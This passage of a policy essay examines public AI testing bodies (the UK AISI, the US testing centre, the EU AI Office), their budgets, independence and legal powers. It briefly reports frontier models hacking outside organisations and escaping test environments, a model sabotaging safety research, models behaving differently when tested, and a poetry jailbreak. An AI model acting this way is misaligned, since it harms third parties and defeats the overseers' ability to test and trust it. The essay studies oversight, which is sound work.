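This also affects the companies' incentives. A large penalty encourages precautions only if a careful company is less likely to suffer it than a careless one. If the outcome depends on which adviser wins an argument, a developer may get more protection from lobbying than from better safeguards.

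The administration did give a safety-related reason for the controls. A senior official blamed them on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If Anthropic did brush off a serious weakness, the controls punished the right behaviour. However, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that same month, so other developers had no test result to learn from.

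### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. On 2 August 2026 the office gained powers over the makers of general-purpose models that neither AISI nor the American centre has. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence:

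1. The office can demand technical documents and other information from a developer.
2. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access for this, including to source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

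Before the second and third steps, the office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, more than a hundred times AISI's yearly budget.

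### The EU AI Office's staff

The office has struggled to find people to use these powers. The original plan was for 140 employees, 80 of them still to be hired by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* In autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 employees, but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

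Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed much of this to slow recruitment and low pay. Recent posts offered between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they appear, but the top of the range was still well below AISI's. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff had left for AISI.

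The AI Office has since grown to more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told a member of the European Parliament (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower count for the unit that evaluates models. By either count, the group is small for supervising every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

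The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission hopes to add about 40 during 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Pour Demain, an AI policy non-profit, has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Those 40 posts aren't certain, though. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) makes them subject to the 2027 budget and allows the Commission to cancel them. The contracts initially last one year, and the office can extend them to six years in total. Someone who applied at the deadline in September 2026 might start work four to fifteen months later.

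Applicants to the AI Office must also be EU citizens with a working knowledge of two EU languages. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on safeguards, is American and couldn't apply to the AI Office without an EU passport.

### Enforcement so far

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it looked into incidents that summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked outside organisations during tests. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and asked for more (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, citing Euronews). AISI could also have asked, but the companies would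 have been free to refuse.

In early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and these might open that month or in January. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation opened in December would begin four to five months after OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July. That is about as long as AISI thought it took for hacking abilities to double. Delay would harm an investigation less than a model test, because a new model doesn't change whether a company broke the law last summer. But if the companies' precautions are inadequate, they may stay that way until the case is over.

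The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, is mildly encouraging. It opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's main duties taking effect in August 2023. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously because of them. The team behind the cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases, which the AI Office lacks.

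A more basic problem is that the AI Act may not cover the break-ins, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, which is when they happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law reaches models that escape a test environment. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have strong powers over released models but weak ones before release, when these accidents occurred. AISI at least has access before release, by invitation.

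The office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the law's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. At present, a false declaration could be very expensive for a developer, but only if the 40 or so people responsible for catching it do so.

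### A university team with a grant

Academics can publish unfavourable findings about a developer without government permission, and anyone can test a model once it is released. The New York Times reported that academics in Italy recently used poetry to trick an AI model into giving bomb-related instructions. Results like this can embarrass a company into fixing its product.

By then, however, the product is already in use. A university team usually can't examine a model before release or search a developer's records, and if the company ignores its paper, the team can do little except publish more research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, recommend that governments subsidise researchers' access to frontier models. This would help somewhat, but the developer would still decide who sees a model early.

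University teams may therefore contribute most by supplying tests to a body with better access to models. A team could spend a year designing a test for sabotage or deception, and AISI or the AI Office could then run it on models the team will never see. The team would stay independent, and its test would be run early enough to affect the models' release.

### Whether a small budget can be enough

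AISI may be able to restrain the leading companies even though its budget is tiny beside what they spend on AI. Most of their money goes on building and running models, and checking a model can cost far less than building it, as the six-hour attack on OpenAI's chatbot suggests.

Finding flaws is cheap because one is enough. If a company claims that its safeguards hold and a tester gets past them, the claim is false, however much the company spent on them. It costs far more to confirm that a model is safe. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, then with 95% confidence

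true failure rate < 3/n (approximately)

To show that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. If each run costs £5, the first result costs £15,000 and the second £15 million. Testing one model for one kind of failure could therefore take more than a fifth of AISI's yearly budget. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the test, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

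A small public body should therefore leave the burden of proof with the developer and spend its own money looking for flaws in the developer's argument. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports work roughly like this. METR could conclude that Anthropic hadn't ruled out danger from its models, and didn't have to prove that the models were dangerous.

Some safety research is also fairly cheap. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate the areas they knew about from a list of 105 research areas. The experts judged whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Six of the ten most promising areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities.

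Eight other areas were important but needed more than $10 million. They involved either security engineering, such as protecting models from theft, or understanding how models work internally. AISI's two-year budget could pay for about 17 programmes of $10 million if AISI spent it on nothing else. The American centre could pay for about three if Congress keeps its appropriation at the present level.

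The survey is a rough guide at best, because only three or four people rated most of the top areas. The researchers had also mainly invited people who had published in the areas on the list, and most scientists would say their own field could use another $10 million. Still, the broad result is plausible, since a good test needs a few skilled people and some computing power, whereas securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service is a large engineering project.

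Small budgets cover fewer tests as testing becomes more expensive. Developers' salaries push up the cost of staff, and computing costs grow as well, because a model takes much longer to attack a simulated network than to answer a quiz. If the cost of a thorough test doubled every year and the budget stayed the same, a public body could afford only an eighth as many tests after three years. AISI's priority access to public computers gives it some protection from rising costs that a university team or a small non-profit wouldn't have.

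### Crowding out

Public safety work could also replace what companies would have done themselves. Suppose a developer plans to spend £10 million on testing. The government then does £4 million of similar testing for free, and the developer cuts its own budget to £7 million and moves the other £3 million into making its models more capable. Total testing has gone up by only £1 million, so three-quarters of the public money has been crowded out:

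extra safety work = public spending × (1 − share crowded out) = 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1

Taxpayers might still benefit from the other £3 million, because tests that the company used to do on itself would now be done by a public body, which has less reason to read the results favourably. But taxpayers would also have indirectly funded faster AI development from a safety budget.

Governments can pay for work that has no commercial buyer, and doing so wouldn't displace private spending because companies were never going to fund that work. For instance, no developer has much reason to fund a public comparison of how readily its own and its rivals' models sabotage safety research, and most company boards would be reluctant to fund theoretical work that may take ten years to produce results.

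This is a good reply, but officials may find it hard to act on. Anthropic says that its safety research has commercial value, and it isn't always clear in advance which research will have it. In the O'Brien survey, monitoring AI agents and testing models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons scored nearly the same for promise (19.7 and 20.2 out of 25). But any business that gives an agent access to its accounts has a reason to pay for monitoring, while hardly any customer will pay extra for a weapons test. A funder choosing between the two should probably prefer the weapons tests, because less of the money would replace private spending.

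Public testing can also make a product look officially approved. Reich thought the companies had been easy to persuade because voluntary testing suited them. They could say someone else had checked their models, and the testing might help protect them from liability after a disaster. He often worried that people would mistake the American institute for a safety certification agency. Its staff were "always at pains" to deny this, since they tested for a few national security risks and did not assess a model's ordinary uses.

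Customers may assume that a government test covered more than it did. If a hospital hears that the government tested whether a chatbot would help with bioweapons and concludes that its medical advice is sound, the developer has less reason to improve that advice. A testing body can reduce this risk by publishing what it didn't test as prominently as what it did.

The size of either effect is still mostly guesswork, because developers don't publish comparable safety budgets. If they did, researchers could apply the method Tham and colleagues used for late grants to company spending on topics with and without new public money.

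An easier test is to compare Anthropic's spending on its own hacking and safeguard tests for Mythos 5.1, which AISI didn't check before release, with its spending on the same tests for similar models that AISI examined. If AISI had been doing work that Anthropic would otherwise have paid for, Anthropic should have spent more on Mythos 5.1. If its spending stayed about the same, crowding out is probably small, at least for that kind of testing. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the figures.

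The seal of approval would be easier to study because researchers wouldn't need a company's cooperation. They could give two groups of customers versions of a safety document that differ only in whether they mention the government's tests, then ask both groups how much they would trust the model for uses the tests didn't cover.

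## Credibility: independence from companies and from politicians

People act on a test result only if they trust whoever published it. Credibility is well-founded confidence that a body will report what it finds, even when the finding is unwelcome to companies or ministers. The confidence must be well founded because people can trust a body more than it deserves, as Reich feared they would with the early American institute.

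Publicly funded testers don't have to please the companies they examine, but they depend on the politicians who set their budget and choose their boss. Those politicians may have their own reasons to suppress a result, for instance if they have just announced a new data centre with the company concerned.

Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a tester catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. If it publishes a share *q* of its bad findings, then when the public has heard nothing bad about a model,

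chance that the model is dangerous = 0.2 × (1 − 0.8*q*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − 0.8*q*) + 0.8]

If the tester publishes everything, hearing nothing bad lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. If it publishes half of its bad findings, the chance is 13%, and if it publishes none, the chance stays at 20% however good the tests are. A perfect tester that withheld half of its bad findings would leave the chance at 11%, which is worse than the 9% left by a tester that caught only 60% of dangerous models but published every case. Once testers are reasonably competent, giving them more freedom to publish may help the public more than improving their tests.

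### Why a government might give up control

In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues for putting some public bodies beyond politicians' control because elected politicians find it hard to make promises that last. For example, a minister may sincerely promise in January to publish every test result, but want to break that promise in June if a bad result could wreck a deal with a developer. Companies and voters can see this coming, so they don't fully believe the promise even in January.

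The minister can make a commitment believable by handing the decision to someone who doesn't care about the deal and whom the minister can't easily dismiss. Central banks are the usual example. Many governments gave them control of interest rates partly because few people believed that politicians would keep rates high before an election. An agency whose head always did what the minister wanted would not make the commitment any more believable.

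Voters can't remove the head of such an agency either, but Majone thought governments could hold agencies to account in other ways, such as narrow legal goals, a duty to give reasons, and review by the courts. He also thought they should stay out of decisions that mainly take from one group to give to another.

The strength of this objection depends on the agency's powers. If it can take a model off the market, it has to weigh lost growth against a lower risk of disaster. Voters disagree about that trade-off, and there is a good case for leaving it to someone they elected. If the agency only tests models and publishes the results, politicians still make the decision, and voters have more information to judge them by. So an independent tester is much easier to defend on democratic grounds than an independent regulator.

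### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI's budget for its own work comes from the Treasury, but OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about 21%, of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The project also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as backers, but doesn't disclose how much they gave. The companies' total share must therefore be higher than 21%.

OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects, and only lets the fund support more of the projects that experts have already vetted. But the UK AI Security Institute's published rules for the round allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria".

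Both statements could be accurate. OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, months after applications closed, so it may have joined too late to score any. But according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were already backers when the fund launched in July 2025. They could have scored applications, and OpenAI's assurance doesn't cover them. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. AISI could clear this up by publishing which funders scored which applications.

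Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to developers. The UK government named seven people on the advisory board, including Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another member, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisory board guides the fund's research focus, so these ties could matter even if no adviser sees an application.

Still, the risk from this money seems fairly small, because alignment research seldom involves judging a particular product. The more plausible danger is that the fund will avoid topics its donors dislike. If OpenAI withdrew, the fund would lose about 12 of its 60 projects at the average grant size, but it wouldn't have to close.

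If developers paid the same 21% share of AISI's testing budget of £66 million a year, however, they would provide about £14 million. AISI's managers would have to consider the risk of losing that money before publishing a damaging report on any developer.

### Staff, shares and access

Governments can keep developers' money out of testing more easily than they can keep out developers' former employees. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a company that builds one. Irving came to AISI from Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, the head of AI safety at the American centre in the summer of 2026 was Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models.

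Government testers who used to work for a developer may be lenient towards old colleagues or still own shares in the company. They may also have adopted its view of which risks matter without realising it. But they know where a developer is likely to have cut corners, and some left because they disapproved of what they saw. A government that refused to hire them would get independent testers whom developers could easily fool.

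Owning shares is the simplest of these conflicts to resolve, because the owner can sell them, as Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic. The sale removed his financial interest in the company's success and is good evidence of his sincerity, since he gave up the chance of a fortune.

Testers' future jobs are harder to regulate than their shareholdings. AISI's staff often plan to stay for only a few years, and an engineer who hopes to work at OpenAI in 2028 has some reason to avoid antagonising the company in 2026. A government could ban its testers from joining a company they had recently tested, but a long ban would put off many of the people it wants to hire.

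AISI's dependence on voluntary access probably threatens its independence more than any of its staff's personal ties do. An engineer with a conflict of interest can withdraw from a test, but AISI as a whole still needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's next model.

### How capture would show itself

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to check. A captured tester could serve developers without lying. It could drop the tests that companies find most awkward, soften a report after the developer has commented on it, or publish only once a model is on sale, when the finding can no longer delay the release.

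From the public evidence, AISI doesn't look captured, since it has published unwelcome findings such as Mythos Preview's sabotage of safety research. But it keeps much of its work private, so if it had dropped a test or softened a finding, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Comparing AISI's reports with those of testers who examined the same model and needed nothing from its developer could help reveal capture. If AISI's were consistently milder, that would be a bad sign. What AISI publishes now that Anthropic has left it out of the Mythos 5.1 tests could also be evidence. If its reports on Anthropic became gentler than its reports on other companies, fear of losing access would be a likely explanation. One mild report would prove little, since the model might just be safer.

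### The American centre loses its directors and its voice

Political pressure on the American centre has been much easier to see. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reported that he was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to the company. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it wouldn't let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

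It is reasonable to worry about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models, but the administration could have dealt with a conflict of interest by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. It also doesn't seem to have been applying a general rule, because the centre kept Christiano, who came from OpenAI.

Chris Fall took over that month. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In early June officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

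Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, also became the centre's acting director. In November, more than 100 days later, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head.

By then the White House was taking closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information in October about a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials later told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

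The White House's influence may have begun before the autumn. Reuters reported a senior Commerce official's claim that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, or around April. Cairncross was also among the officials who ordered the centre to stop publishing in June. If both accounts are right, an official in the president's office was helping to run the centre at the time.

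The halt wasn't complete. In July NIST posted a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the American institute and Britain's AISI. It found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Perhaps officials were happy to publicise a foreign rival's faults. AISI's involvement may also have mattered, because an American ban wouldn't have stopped it from publishing. If so, joint testing gives each institute some protection from its own government.

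### Executive Order 14409

The halt to publication followed an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409. It set up a new process for checking how well AI models can hack:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
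3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and officials choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Every step that involves developers is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The agencies have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention the American centre. Gizmodo reported that some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to tell the public or Congress anything.

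The case for secrecy is serious. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and officials worried that criminals or hostile states might use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that a civilian laboratory doesn't, and it could hardly use that knowledge in a public test.

But this justifies keeping some details secret, not stopping the reports. AISI's report on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities described how far the model had got without giving instructions for hacking. The order's tests also cover only hacking, whereas the centre studies biological and chemical weapons too.

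The timing is also awkward for the administration. Officials described the halt as a pause while agencies put the order into effect. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the new process, but the centre still wasn't publishing in early November. The work may have been harder than expected, but without an end date the pause is difficult to distinguish from a ban.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, the essay argues, nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake. Even an honest NSA would have trouble earning public trust, because people outside government would have no evidence to base it on.

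### Whether closeness to the president helps

ABC News reported that some people think the centre would be better off nearer to the White House, where it could gain more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the move was planned because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The centre's small part in the export-control decisions showed that it did have a problem with influence. Its officials might have mattered more if they had worked near the people who made those decisions.

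The British experience gives this view some support. Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and AISI now belongs to the department at the centre of government, but it has kept publishing. Ministers could probably stop it, since AISI is as much a part of the government as the American centre is, but so far they seem not to have interfered with its unwelcome findings.

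A testing body can therefore be close to politicians and remain credible, but the American centre moved towards the White House after it had lost the ability to speak publicly. AISI can brief the prime minister in private and then publish, so ministers who ignore a warning risk embarrassment later, whereas the American centre can only brief. ABC News reported critics' fears that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. As long as the centre publishes nothing, the public couldn't tell if they did.

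### Objections from both parties

Members of both parties in Congress have objected to the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June, supporting the NSA's role but asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that the centre's reports help other researchers and warn American businesses about security holes in Chinese models.

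In August the Democrat Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick on behalf of the Democrats on the House committee that studies competition with China's ruling party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to explain the changes of director, the deleted web pages and the halt to publication. He was especially concerned that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

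This agreement between the parties is encouraging, but it may be shallow. Both letters focus on Chinese models, and American politicians risk little by demanding that a government laboratory publish the faults of a Chinese product. Neither letter gives much attention to what the centre might say about OpenAI or Anthropic. If a report threatened an American developer's sales just before an election, the centre might lose political support.

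OpenAI has also called for a stronger, better-funded centre. It may sincerely want better testing, and a well-known government tester could also help it reassure its customers. A developer's support would be more convincing if it continued after the centre had published something damaging about that developer.

### What the Supreme Court changed

Majone's solution is to appoint someone whom politicians can't easily dismiss. In the United States that has become much harder. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional.

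The majority's reasoning is close to the democratic objection to Majone. The Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, so voters know whom to blame when officials use that power badly. If the president can't fire an official, voters can't hold the president responsible for what that official does. The Court also doubted that protected agencies are free of politics, since officials who no longer fear the president may pay more attention to Congress instead.

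That last point is a valid concern for anyone designing an AI tester. Congress controls the budget, and a committee chair whose district has a large data centre could also pressure the tester. But a president can fire one person more easily than Congress can agree on a punishment, so a tester that depends on Congress may still have more freedom than one that depends on the president.

The decision doesn't directly affect the American centre, because no law ever protected its director from removal. It probably rules out the obvious stronger alternative, an AI commission whose members serve fixed terms and can make rules, demand information and impose fines. Congress could still create such a commission, but the president could remove its members at will.

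According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress could also require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, or stop a commission from acting unless enough members are present or a large majority agrees. These rules would make it harder for a president to control the agency, but they would also slow it down. If an agency needs votes from both parties to publish a finding about a model, the finding could easily come out after the model's release.

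A body that only tests and reports may still have real protection. The Court left room for offices that don't use executive power, and it mentioned powers of "an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress make laws. It also didn't decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head, as the centre's director would be. Earlier cases allowed such protection for officials with limited duties and no power to make policy, which describes a model tester fairly well.

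So American law may now require a tester that can fine OpenAI to answer to the president. A tester that can only inform Congress might be able to publish against the president's wishes, but it would need some other way to get access to the models. A court might reject even this limited independence, since the majority's broad language about the president's control could reach further than the case required.

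For 40 years, judges generally deferred to agencies' expertise by accepting their reasonable readings of unclear laws. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. The case began when herring fishing companies objected to paying for observers that an agency wanted on their boats. An agency that wanted AI developers to pay for their own inspectors would therefore be wise to seek a law that explicitly requires it.

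This matters more for AI than for fishing, because Congress can't foresee what models will be able to do in five years and will be tempted to use vague terms such as "severe risk". If a developer challenged a regulator's reading of such a term, a judge would decide which reading was best and wouldn't have to accept the regulator's. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that the two decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies, and proposes a clearinghouse for private auditors partly for that reason. The concern about regulators is reasonable, but *Loper Bright* has little effect on a body that issues no binding rules.

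### What putting the centre into law would protect

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would give the centre a basis in law for the first time. Transformer argued that this would help to insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish it. The claim about abolition is easier to accept than the one about influence, since the bill as introduced would have prevented few of the events of 2026.

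| Event in 2026 | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| White House removes the director after four days | No. The bill doesn't limit dismissals |
| Commerce deletes pages about testing agreements | No. Nothing in the bill requires the department to publish them |
| Officials stop the centre's reports | Probably not. The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to |
| No permanent director after July | Only partly. Commerce would have three months to appoint the first director, but no deadline for replacing one |
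| Staff report informally to the White House | Probably not. The centre would stay inside NIST, but the director could send advice directly to White House bodies |
| Centre has little say over export controls | Perhaps. The director would have a place in any formal White House process on AI policy |

The power to publish would have some value. At present, a director who wants to release a report has no law to cite. Under the bill, an official who wanted to stop the release would have to pressure or replace the director. That could be embarrassing, but the events of April suggest that this White House would be willing to do it.

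The bill would also give developers a veto over some of what the centre publishes. Information that a company provides for the centre's work would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections may persuade nervous companies to cooperate. But if a developer lent the centre an unreleased model and the centre found that it helps with bioweapons, the developer could argue that the finding reveals information the company provided, even though the centre produced the finding itself. After *Loper Bright*, a judge wouldn't have to accept the centre's interpretation of the law.

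The law would expire after five years, so the centre would need Congress to renew it just when it might have built up a reputation. The centre could hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on pay and appointments. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered amendments to lift that cap and to raise the budget to $100 million a year, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

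Even so, the centre would probably be better off with the law than without it. The commerce secretary would have to send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget and goals, which would make it harder to underfund it without anyone noticing. Engineers might also be more willing to join an office that is likely to exist in three years. The committee approved the bill unanimously, perhaps partly because it gives the centre so little power over anyone.

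### A tester that may not publish

A testing body could have excellent staff, early access to every model and a report ready within a week, but no permission to publish. Whether it could still act as a counterweight would depend on who read its reports and what they did in response.

In the earlier example, a company skips a precaution unless its expected penalty for doing so is more than 4. Suppose the body catches half of all such lapses. If it can publish, and each bad report costs the company 10 in lost sales, the expected penalty is 5 and the company takes the precaution. If it can't publish, the penalty depends on officials. Suppose they can delay the release, at a cost to the company of 20, but do so after only one in four bad reports:

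expected penalty = 0.5 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5

The company would skip the precaution, and would change its mind only if officials acted on more than 40% of the bad reports it expected them to receive (4 ÷ 10). So a tester that reports in secret can be a counterweight if someone with power reads its reports and reliably acts on them. Spy agencies work on much the same principle, and nobody thinks their reports are useless just because the public can't see them.

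However, politicians are likely to be unreliable readers, for the reasons Majone gave. Ministers can ignore a secret warning about a popular company without political consequences, because voters will never learn of it. If they know the warning will be made public in a month, they have a reason to act before then. Publication puts pressure on the government as well as the developer, which may be one reason governments dislike it.

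The public also can't check whether a secret tester is doing its job, so it couldn't be a credible counterweight even if it did act as one. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was forcing changes to every new model or approving all of them without scrutiny.

A government could reduce this problem while revealing very little that would help an attacker. The tester could publish which models it had examined, how long it had them and whether it had recommended changes, and send the details to a committee of legislators with security clearance. The tester could also say when officials had blocked a report, much as METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted its November assessments.

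The American centre had no such arrangement in the autumn of 2026, and judging by the export-control decisions, it couldn't rely on anyone to read its private reports either. It may well have been doing excellent work, but developers had little to fear from it, and the public had no way to know what it had found.

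## Designs that make public money faster

Governments have several ways to spend research money faster, each of which shortens one or more of the stages between setting a budget and starting the work. This usually weakens whatever those stages protected. Class approvals did this for hiring at AISI, and other designs do it for grants and purchases.

### Programme managers instead of committees

Public funders usually have a panel of experts score applications, then fund the highest scorers. DARPA, the American military's research agency, instead hires programme managers for a few years. Each manager designs a programme, picks the projects and can end the ones that disappoint. This shortens the review stage, because the manager doesn't have to win over a committee. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, James Phillips, a former science adviser to Boris Johnson, tells a story from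 the agency's early days. The agency's director and a programme manager agreed in a 20-minute conversation to spend about $1 million on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that agencies of this type need flexible administration and programme directors with real authority. They think the approach suits research with a clear mission, on a technology that is in the slow early stage of its development and poorly served by the existing system. Much alignment research fits that description, but testing a new AI model before its release doesn't, because it is a known task with a deadline.

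The successes that the model's supporters often cite can't show that programme managers choose projects better than committees do, because any agency that backs hundreds of risky projects should have a few famous results. For example, *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits a DARPA programme manager, Dan Wattendorf, with the vision behind an early effort to develop mRNA vaccines.

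ARPA-E, a similar agency for energy, offers better evidence because researchers have compared its grantees with other companies. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 clean-energy start-ups that it funded in 2010. These start-ups produced more patents than every comparison group, including rejected applicants. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-energy start-ups. The sample is small, and the study can't separate the effect of the programme managers from the effect of the money.

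### ARIA's legal freedoms

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of DARPA, in February 2022, and the government committed £800 million to it. The law exempts ARIA from the detailed procurement rules that public bodies normally have to follow when they buy goods and services. It also lets ARIA give extra weight to research that is likely to fail. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), ARIA will probably achieve only a small fraction of its goals in full.

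Phillips, who helped set up ARIA, describes another freedom that may matter more. A government programme usually needs a business case that sets out years ahead what it will do. ARIA's was essentially empty, and its board and chair have the main responsibility for managing its money. This arrangement would remove most of the nine approvals on Westgarth's list.

Phillips defends this by arguing that the usual checks can waste money. He recalls meetings in which everyone agreed that a rule would damage an investment's value for money, but kept it so they could show a parliamentary committee they had followed the process. If he remembers these meetings accurately, the rules had become red tape in Bozeman's sense.

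Ministers also have less control over ARIA's managers than the White House has over the American testing centre. They can remove ARIA's executive board members, or block new ones, only on national security grounds. (They can dismiss the chair and most other non-executive members much more easily.)

Computer Weekly's *Parliament bill to create the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency* describes a more controversial exemption, which frees ARIA from having to answer freedom of information requests. The government argued that answering them would burden a small agency. But Unlock Democracy's *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* pointed out that DARPA has to answer such requests, even though it works on national security. ARPA-H, the American health agency built on the same model, answers them too. So an agency can apparently give its programme managers broad discretion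 without this exemption.

ARIA is still accountable in some ways. The government's chief auditor examines its accounts, ARIA reports to Parliament every year, and an ombudsman can investigate complaints. These checks mostly come after ARIA has spent the money.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann dates the programme's original thesis to early 2024. The aim then was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in settings where mistakes are dangerous. One group would build mathematical tools, another would develop an AI "gatekeeper" to provide safety guarantees, and a third would test it on problems such as balancing an energy grid.

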